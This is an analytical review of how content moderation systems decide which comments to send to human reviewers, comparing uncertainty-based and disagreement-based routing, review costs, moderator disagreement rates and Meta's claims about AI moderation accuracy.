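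Accuracy can mislead when few comments are toxic. Kivlichan and colleagues counted 2.5% of Civil Comments as toxic, which implies a stricter cut-off than a simple majority. A classifier that labelled every comment harmless would be 97.5% accurate, while their standard BERT classifier was 96.3% accurate. They therefore preferred a collaborative version of AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random toxic comment ranks above a random harmless one, and the collaborative version in effect moves the toxic comments that moderators review to the top of the ranking and the harmless ones they review to the bottom.

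They trained the classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on both Wikipedia and Civil Comments, to imitate a platform whose comments differ from the training data. The reviewer read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, in one of two orders. The toxicity order starts with the comments that have the highest probability of toxicity, p. The uncertainty order starts with the comments whose p is closest to 0.5, where p × (1 − p) is highest.

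Reviewing the most uncertain comments first raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and collaborative AUROC by about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review order improved AUROC more than any change of model did. A reviewer who starts with the highest toxicity scores mostly confirms classifications that were already correct.

The advantage depends on how much the reviewer can read. Review efficiency cannot exceed the classifier's error rate divided by the share reviewed. With 3.7% of Civil Comments misclassified and 20% reviewed, at most 19% of reviews can correct a mistake, so a gain of 30 points is possible only at small review shares. The toxicity order did better than the uncertainty order in some tests. With models trained on cross-entropy, it had the higher review efficiency on Civil Comments when the reviewer read 2% of them. On Wikipedia, it gave higher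 combined accuracy once the reviewer read more than 10%. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to false alarms outnumbering missed toxic comments, since a reviewer who starts with the highest scores eventually reaches many false alarms. The missed toxic comments have low scores, so the reviewer reaches them last.

The best system on Civil Comments was badly calibrated. It averaged ten BERT models trained with focal loss, and its expected calibration error was 0.200, compared with 0.014 for the same kind of ensemble trained with cross-entropy. Focal loss separated toxic from harmless comments better, which mattered more for collaborative AUROC than calibration did.

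### When to stop reviewing

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, measured how performance rises with the share of texts reviewed, starting with the most uncertain. One of their datasets contains 40,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They report a version of F1 that equals accuracy for a yes-or-no label. DistilBERT scored 94.1% alone and 99.4% after a perfect reviewer corrected the most uncertain 23.9% of comments.

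By these figures, about 22% of the reviews corrected a mistake, and the reviewer caught 89% of all mistakes. A reviewer reading comments at random would have to read about 89% of them to do as well. The paper bases its claim of saving up to 73% of the effort on this comparison. More elaborate ways of estimating uncertainty hardly helped. With only DistilBERT's ordinary probabilities, the reviewer reached the same accuracy by reading 24.5% of the comments.

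Andersen and Maalej propose stopping the review where its lead over random review is largest, which is when the next batch of comments would contain the same share of mistakes as the whole collection, here about 6%. The rule doesn't account for how long a review takes or how much harm a mistake does. A site with 10,000 comments a day would need 2,390 reviews, or 24 hours of work at 100 comments an hour. A newsroom with only four hours of moderator time would have to stop much earlier.

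The yield was lower in a study with human reviewers, *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026). A language model labelled conversations between software developers, and an automated check flagged 1,874 of them, about 1.5% of the collection. Two annotators with experience of studying toxicity on GitHub reviewed the flagged conversations in about 16 hours and changed 169 labels, a review efficiency of 9%, or one correction about every six minutes. In 155 of the 169 cases, the model had missed toxicity. Nobody reviewed the other 98.5%, so the share of all mistakes that the annotators caught is unknown.

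### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Large language models can apply a written policy without training on labelled comments, but a platform still needs to know when to trust their answers. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict when a language model is wrong.

The language model decides whether a piece of content belongs to a category such as hate or violence. It can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A second model, a simple regression, uses the probabilities of these answers, the language model's stated confidence and whether it chose an inconclusive answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the content goes to a person.

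Of the two inconclusive answers, "inconclusive evidence" is for content that is unclear or lacks context, such as a video without a transcript. Bachar and colleagues would send such content to a senior reviewer. The other answer, "inconclusive definition", is for cases that the policy does not cover, which should lead someone to amend the policy. Fewer than 5% of cases were inconclusive. The inconclusive answers helped predict mistakes, most visibly for two small Gemini models, but the experiments did not test whether the supposed policy gaps were real.

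The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on about 900 judgements of English text, of which 150 were wrong. The numbers of mistakes caught follow from the reported F1 scores.

| | Best single signal | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for separating right from wrong answers | 0.836 | 0.935 |
| Judgements sent to a person | 331 | 148 |
| Mistakes caught, of 150 | 117 | 105 |
| Share of reviews that correct a mistake | 35% | 71% |
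| Reported cost | $132 | $38 |

The second model catches nearly as many mistakes with fewer than half the reviews. However, the reported costs exaggerate the saving. If M is the cost of a missed mistake and R the cost of a review, the formula is:

cost = M × missed mistakes − M × caught mistakes + R × reviews

Catching a mistake already saves M, because the mistake no longer counts as missed, so subtracting M again counts the saving twice. Bachar and colleagues set R at about 0.64 M. Without the second subtraction, trusting every answer costs 150 M, and using the second model costs 45 M + 148 × 0.64 M, or about 140 M. That is a saving of 7%, while their dollar figures imply 70% ($38 instead of $127). The single signal costs 245 M, much more than no review.

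A batch of reviews reduces the total cost only if the share that corrects a mistake is greater than R/M, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. For the second model, that share is 71%, barely above the required 64%. If a review cost a tenth as much as a mistake, the same choices would cost 60 M with the second model and 66 M with the single signal. Both would then save more than half the cost, and the difference between them would be small.

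The second model had a higher AUROC than the best single signal for all seven language models tested on text, but for only three of the nine tested on short videos. All of these language models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current ones.

### Five agents and their reasons

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) looked for comments that people disagree about, whether or not a model gets them wrong. They gave GPT-5.4 Nano five prompts, each describing a moderator with a different priority: preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression or following the law. Each "agent" independently decided whether to keep or remove a comment and gave its reasons.

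Software then turned each set of reasons into a list of numbers and measured how similar the five lists were. Reasons count as similar if the average similarity is at least 0.72, a threshold chosen on 200 separate comments. Verdicts count as agreeing if at least four of the five match. Combining these two tests gives four patterns. The last column of the table shows how much people disagreed about the comments, based on the spread of their ratings and scaled from 0 to 1.

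| Pattern | Reasons | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split 3 to 2 | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split 3 to 2 | 635 | 0.73 |

Wawer and Chudziak expected convergent disagreement to reveal conflicts of values, because the agents notice the same things but weigh them differently. In one example, a commenter complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. The agents all noted the degrading language and the political context. Those concerned with harm and community norms would remove the comment, and those concerned with free expression and law would keep it. But Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the split might also come from missing context, since nobody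 can tell who "these people" are.

People did disagree most about the comments with this pattern. Convergent agreement, where the agents reach the same verdict for similar reasons, should be the safest pattern to automate, but people disagreed considerably more about those comments than about the ones on which the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons. With only 41 comments, this is weak evidence, but it gives a platform little reason to treat similar reasons as a sign that a decision is safe.

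The whole method ranked a comment from the most disputed quarter above one from the rest 72% of the time, an AUROC of 0.72. Vote entropy, which uses only how evenly the verdicts split, scored 0.66, and the similarity of the reasons alone scored 0.68. A supervised model trained on 200 comments with human ratings scored 0.73. With 1,000 test comments, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the method's lead over vote entropy is probably real, but its difference from the supervised model is too small to distinguish from noise. The method needs no human ratings for training, though choosing the threshold required some, and it uses five model responses per comment.

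### Disagreement between models and between people

Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to disagreement between people. Gomez and colleagues trained copies of toxicity classifiers with different random seeds, and the copies disagreed only because of chance in training. Two randomly chosen copies of one classifier gave different answers on about 8% of texts.

Gomez and colleagues found that the model copies tended to disagree more on texts that had divided annotators, even though the copies had learned only from majority labels. Texts on which only the copies disagree are good candidates for review because a person can easily settle them, but the copies' disagreement is not evidence that readers disagree.

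The developer creates much of the disagreement among prompted agents by choosing their prompts. An agent told to protect speech and another told to prevent harm will often reach different verdicts. The five agents split 3 to 2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five the same prompt, the method's F1 for finding disputed comments fell from 0.59 to 0.50, slightly below that of the simpler similarity measure. Random variation between responses was therefore not enough, and the prompts had to represent differences that also divide people.

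### Three targets for review

A platform might want moderators to review the comments that the model gets wrong, those that readers disagree about, or those where a mistake would do serious harm. In an invented example, a site has 1,000 comments and time to review 100 of them. The model makes a mistake when its answer differs from the one most people would give, and the harm is measured by the number of people who see the comment.

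| Group | Comments | People who dissent from the majority | Software's mistakes | Views per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar slang | 100 | 5% | 40 | 100 |
| Harsh political remarks | 100 | 40% | 20 | 100 |
| Popular threads | 100 | 2% | 10 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 700 | 2% | 14 | 100 |

A perfect reviewer who reads the slang corrects 40 mistakes, the most possible with any one group, but sees none of the 100 comments that seriously divide people. Reading the political remarks covers all 100 and corrects 20 mistakes. Reading the popular threads corrects only 10 mistakes, but those affect 20,000 views, compared with 4,000 for the mistakes corrected in the slang and 2,000 for those in the political remarks.

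Real comments do not fall into such separate groups, and the model often gets disputed comments wrong. But a method that is good for finding mistakes can still be poor for finding disputes, and vice versa. Ranking by the classifier's uncertainty is meant to find mistakes, while Villate-Castillo and colleagues' disagreement output and the five agents are meant to find disputes. MURE and CARE therefore have to be separate measures. The difference may also help explain why the annotators' actual disagreement added so little when Bisharat and colleagues used it to find mistakes.

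Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show why the most uncertain comments are not always the most valuable to review. Suppose an insult has a 50% chance of breaking the rules, and wrongly leaving it up or wrongly removing it does 1 unit of harm. Without review, the expected harm is 0.5 whatever the software does. Suppose another comment has a 10% chance of being a real threat. Leaving a threat up does 20 units of harm, and removing a harmless comment does 1. The expected harm is therefore 2 if the software leaves the comment up and 0.9 if it removes it. Even if the software makes the better choice and removes the comment, a review prevents 0.9 units of expected harm, almost twice as much as for the insult.

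Lykouris and Weng also account for the time that comments spend waiting for review. Their rule sends a comment to a person only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it causes for others, so the standard for review rises when the queue is long, which a fixed ambiguity threshold does not allow. Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, used queueing theory and simulation to study similar problems in Facebook's review system. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 that work out at about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

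Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated review aimed at the most harmful mistakes, using a day of Twitter posts. They ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. About 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets, and two thirds received none. For English, preventing 80% of that engagement would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while reviewing 80% of hateful tweets would cost 8.2%. But for German, preventing 80% of the engagement would cost $20.7 million, more than the $13.6 million for reviewing 80% of hateful tweets.

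Finding a serious error helps only if the reviewer can correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk Is Not Review Value* with 720 artificial answers about finance and science, built from public datasets. They put deliberate errors in half of the answers and compared a ranking by the risk of error with one that also included how serious an error was and how easily a reviewer could fix it. With 144 reviews, both rankings selected almost only wrong answers, but the first led to about 43 corrections and the second to about 102. A wrong number is easy to replace if the right one is in a table, while an overstated conclusion may have no single correction. The corrections followed fixed rules, so the experiment does not measure how many errors human reviewers would correct. In moderation, a comment may be similarly hard to resolve if the policy has no clear rule for it.

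### When the reviewer is one person

The moderation simulations all treat the reviewer's decision as correct, although Andersen and Maalej acknowledge that people make mistakes. This assumption is hard to justify for disputed comments. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic and the reviewer is effectively a person chosen at random, the reviewer will disagree with the majority 40% of the time.

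In the example above, such a reviewer would reduce mistakes on slang from 40 to 5 and on popular threads from 10 to 2. Mistakes on the political remarks would rise from 20 to 40, because an individual matches the majority on only 60% of those remarks, while the software matches it on 80%.

The disagreement score d gives a general formula, because d/2 is the share of people who dissent from the majority:

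system accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × (review efficiency − average d/2)

The average covers only the comments sent for review. With a perfect reviewer, the last term disappears and the formula becomes the one used by Kivlichan and colleagues. If the reviewer is one ordinary person, review helps only if the model is wrong more often than that person would be.

In Villate-Castillo and colleagues' experiments, the model had misclassified about 41% of the comments it sent for review because of its own uncertainty. If people split 7 to 3 on these comments on average, d/2 is 0.3, and the net benefit falls from 41 to 11 corrections per 100 reviews. If they split 6 to 4, it falls to 1. The best multitask model raised review efficiency by 1.2 percentage points, but that gain would disappear if the average disagreement score of the comments it sent were 0.024 higher. A method that finds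 more disputed comments can therefore make review less useful by this measure, even if it finds slightly more mistakes.

Adding reviewers helps least where people are most divided. If three people vote on a comment that 60% of the population considers toxic, their majority agrees with the population's majority 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one person. Reaching 90% takes about 40 people. On a comment that 80% consider toxic, going from one person to three raises agreement from 80% to 90%. Tonneau and colleagues assumed three reviewers per tweet because their annotators agreed only moderately, and this assumption tripled the estimated cost.

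Matching the majority may also be the wrong goal for a disputed comment, since a platform might want a person to take responsibility for the decision whatever most readers think. But the decision would still depend on which reviewer was working. If readers split 6 to 4 on a comment, two randomly chosen reviewers would disagree 48% of the time, while the same software gives the same answer every time.

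Reviewing disputed comments improves decisions only if the reviewer has something the annotators lacked, such as a detailed policy or the rest of the conversation. If that reduced dissent on the political remarks from 40% to 10%, and the most common answer stayed the same, 100 reviews would cut the mistakes from 20 to 10 instead of doubling them. How much it helps to send disputed comments to moderators therefore depends on how much more consistently moderators judge them than annotators do.

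## Evidence from working moderators and platforms

The value of sending moderators the comments that divide annotators depends on how often moderators disagree among themselves. Only a few studies have measured this, and large platforms publish little about it.

### How often moderators disagree

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, under its own rules. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) knew of only two studies that had directly measured disagreement among such moderators. Both asked moderators to judge comments posted to a large discussion subreddit. In a 2019 study by Lucas and colleagues, two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments. In a 2023 study by Koshy and others, moderators disagreed on 13% of 134 comments (the introduction to *Venire* gives 16%). With samples this small, each figure could easily be off by six percentage points. The moderators'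 answers differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 26% to 28% of cases.

These disagreement rates are not clearly lower than those for annotators, who by Leonardelli and colleagues' estimates would disagree about roughly 15% of ordinary tweets. The comments and rules differ too much for a close comparison, but working moderators evidently disagree about some comments.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. They counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposing actions on it. Disputed comments accounted for 13.5% of all actions, which they describe as one case in seven. But every disputed comment has at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the comments were disputed.

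That figure doesn't measure how often people disagreed with each other. Most comments received only one action, and a decision that nobody checked counts as undisputed. Many disputes were also people correcting crude software. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person last, usually to restore a comment the bot had removed. One filter for a banned topic removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". Alipour and colleagues also report that a bot was involved in only 46% of disputed actions. This is hard to reconcile with the 87%, so it is unclear how many disputes were between people.

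Moderators who overruled a colleague had been moderating for 51 days longer, on average, than the colleague they overruled. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, though senior moderators may also feel freer to overrule others. Among comments with a recorded reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Moderators rarely disputed decisions about formatting.

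The researchers then gave six language models the subreddit's rules and a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 of 0.61 on undisputed comments that only people had handled, and 0.51 on comments that people had disputed. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The model also scored about 0.51 on undisputed comments that a bot had handled, so comments that are hard for a model are not necessarily ones that moderators dispute. The models did not see the rest of the thread, and newer models might do better.

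Professional reviewers have less freedom than Reddit's volunteers. According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, large platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers from using discretion. Policy writers aim for black-and-white rules and often tell reviewers when to escalate a case. Such rules should increase agreement, as detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but they do not guarantee it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people applying the policy of the social network Bluesky reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.27, although they were judging difficult posts on which AI models had disagreed.

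Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, note that platforms do not publish data on moderators' performance. In their own experiment with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, individual moderators working without help from software matched a dataset's labels between 73% and 92% of the time. If the moderators at the two extremes had judged the same posts, they would have disagreed about at least 19% of them. The labels came from crowdworkers, so a low score does not show that a moderator misapplied Snapchat's policy.

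### Giving moderators a prediction of disagreement

Koshy and colleagues built a system, also called Venire, to support Reddit moderators. It predicts which cases are most likely to divide a moderation team and recommends them for review by a panel, which decides by majority vote.

Reddit's logs usually contain only one decision per comment, so a developer cannot calculate the vote shares needed to train the multitask model. Venire instead uses the logs to predict how each moderator would vote, much as jury learning does for annotators, and calculates the chance that two moderators would disagree.

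Koshy and colleagues first tested this on crowdworkers' votes. Sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement to a panel found more disagreements than choosing comments at random, but did little to bring decisions closer to the majority view. Starting a panel when the first person's decision contradicted the predicted majority worked better.

Suppose 90% of a team would remove a comment but the first moderator approves it. If two more moderators vote, both will choose removal and overturn the approval 81% of the time (0.9²). If only 60% of the team would remove the comment, they will overturn the approval 36% of the time (0.6²). If the first moderator had instead removed it in this 60% case, they would reverse the removal 16% of the time (0.4²), even though most of the team agrees with it. A panel therefore helps most when the first moderator disagrees with a large majority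 of the team.

On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, Venire's better strategy sent just over 30% of comments to panels and matched the majority about as often as a panel on every comment would. When crowdworkers applied a real subreddit's rule against rudeness, it had to send about 60% to panels to do the same. Each panel adds one vote, and another if the first two differ. Venire therefore increases the work per comment to make decisions more consistent, whereas collaborative moderation usually aims to reduce the work.

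Six Reddit moderators then tried Venire for about 20 minutes each on a copy of another subreddit's queue. A chart showed them the model's predicted vote for each member of the team. Five said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel, most often because the predictions differed from their own judgment. Only two mentioned starting one because the model predicted a split. Four used the predictions to decide a panel was unnecessary.

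Three participants said the predictions did not change their view of whether to remove a comment. But people may not notice such an influence, and Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule it out. They did not compare decisions or time spent with and without the chart. Bisharat and colleagues suggest showing moderators the predicted distribution of votes, but they call it an open question whether this would improve decisions, because it could bias moderators as easily as inform them.

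### Other help from software

Calabrese and colleagues ran a more careful test of explanations, in which each of the 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third had a general description of the rule, and a third had the relevant words highlighted and labelled. For example, "immigrants" might be labelled as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

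The general description had no measurable effect on speed. Highlighting saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds, with no significant change in accuracy. Over 1,000 posts, that is about 22 minutes out of five hours. Nine moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. Those three had all seen the highlighted posts first, before getting used to the task. The explanations were mostly correct because they came from human annotations, while the best model available at the time produced much less accurate ones. The experiment did not test whether showing probabilities or vote shares would save time.

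Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a way for people to decide in advance when to trust a model. Participants chose keywords, and the system acted on a comment only if it contained a keyword and the model classified it as toxic. An ordinary keyword filter would act on every comment containing a keyword, including harmless ones.

The 240 participants were crowdworkers, not moderators. On Wikipedia comments like those in the model's training data, their rules gave higher precision (the share of reported comments that were toxic) than either the model alone or keyword filters. On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, the rules improved on the model but not on keyword filters. Explanations of the model's predictions did not improve precision on either set of comments. Lai and colleagues mention that they once used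 a version of their model to report comments on a live subreddit, and that the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

### How platforms divide the work

At the Chinese company Tencent, content skips human review if a model's confidence is above a threshold, according to *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025). In a test on stored content, a new model raised the share that skipped review and cut the cost of manual review by 15.3%.

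Meta has also published research on which posts its reviewers should see first. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) summarises the approach as ranking posts by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review would take. Makhijani and colleagues describe another Facebook system, CLARA, which uses reviewers' decisions to estimate how much content breaks the rules and how often reviewers make mistakes. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it treats a reviewer's disagreement with the estimated answer as an error. These descriptions are several years old and may not match Meta's current practice.

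*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, June 2026) reported, citing the news site Axios, that AI was doing half of Meta's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific formats by the end of the year.

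Cutting the number of posts that people review by 90% may save less than 90% of their time. If 90 of 100 posts take ten seconds each and the other ten take a minute each, automating the 90 quick ones cuts review time by only 60%. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, notes that the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing, so the average review may also become harder to bear.

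The number of reviews also does not show whether reviewers really influence decisions. In the literature review *Factors That Matter*, Mahlow (2026) identified 14 factors that affect whether human involvement in partly automated moderation is meaningful. Mahlow adds that researchers still do not sufficiently understand what determines the quality of decisions that people and software make together. Choosing the right comments for review may therefore achieve little if review conditions are poor.

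Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online services to report at least once a year on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must also break these indicators down by official EU language and report the staff they assign to moderation. Article 15 does not define an error, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each platform measured them.

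Staffing figures do let outsiders estimate how much a platform could review. Tonneau and colleagues used X's transparency report and its filing under the EU law for this purpose:

share reviewed = (moderators × posts per hour × hours) / (reviewers per post × posts published)

If 50 moderators each judge 100 posts an hour for six hours, they can make 30,000 judgements a day. If each post needs three reviewers, they can cover 10,000 posts, or 1% of a million. This calculation does not measure how often the three reviewers would agree.

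### What Meta counts as a mistake

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was introducing more advanced AI systems to moderate its apps. In November, several employees criticised the change in the *Guardian*. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that mass layoffs had accompanied the change and that one employee described "skeleton teams". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to staff, the systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left up. Staff also said that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

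Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in its latest tests the new systems made "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" on average while finding 10% more actual violations. In the statement, Meta did not define a mistake or give the human reviewers' error rate. A 13% reduction would lower an error rate of 10% to 8.7%, or one of 2% to 1.74%.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 8% for nine tenths of posts but rises from 10% to 15% for the rest, which might be those in less common languages. The average error rate then falls to 8.7%, a 13% drop. The employees' accounts can't show how common the errors are, and the layoffs may explain the slow corrections better than the software does.

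Trained reviewers can also disagree about the right decision. In a case that Meta's Oversight Board decided in 2024, two of the company's reviewers had reached opposite conclusions about the same video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Policy experts then found no violation, and the board agreed. One reviewer was wrong by the experts' decision, but scoring the reviewers against each other would mark both wrong.

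The choice of standard can greatly change how software compares with people. For example, trained reviewers might split 8 to 2 on every post, while an AI system gives the majority answer on 87% of posts.

| What counts as a mistake | Human reviewer | AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing with one other reviewer | 32% | 27.8% | 13% fewer |
| Disagreeing with the majority of reviewers | 20% | 13% | 35% fewer |

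The same decisions produce a 13% or a 35% improvement, depending on how they are scored. The AI system can achieve either figure by giving the answer most reviewers would give more consistently than one person would, even if it understands the policy no better than the reviewers do. If Meta instead counted successful appeals, it would miss mistakes that nobody appealed. To interpret the 13%, outsiders would need to know which standard Meta used and how often its reviewers disagreed.

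### The missing field trial

A brief search of research preprints found no field trial that sent live content to moderators according to predicted disagreement and measured the review load. One may exist elsewhere, or a platform may have run one without publishing it.

The closest result comes from advertising, where *ARGUS* (2026) reports a live experiment in which a new system handled part of a platform's traffic. The share of ads processed without human involvement rose by 11.2%, and the rate of missed violations fell by 35.2%. The system saved labour by processing "gray-area" ads automatically once the model was confident about them. Routing by disagreement might have sent many of these ads to people. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) reports another live experiment, in which a small model filtered out 97.5% of videos before a larger model checked the rest. The experiment measured how many violations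 the system acted on and its precision, but not moderators' workload.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) gives another reason not to treat these trials as tests of routing by disagreement. On public datasets, an inexpensive commercial model's uncertainty did not reliably predict where annotators disagreed. Asking the model many narrower questions and comparing its answers predicted disagreement better, but did not reduce the cost of its moderation decisions.

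Public records cannot show how often moderators disagree. The EU publishes platforms' stated reasons for individual restrictions, but not their decisions to leave posts up or what a second reviewer would have decided. Reddit's public logs cover both approvals and removals, but only for communities that chose to publish them, and moderators pick which cases to handle. To measure disagreement, a platform would have to give a random sample of comments to a second moderator who cannot see the first decision.
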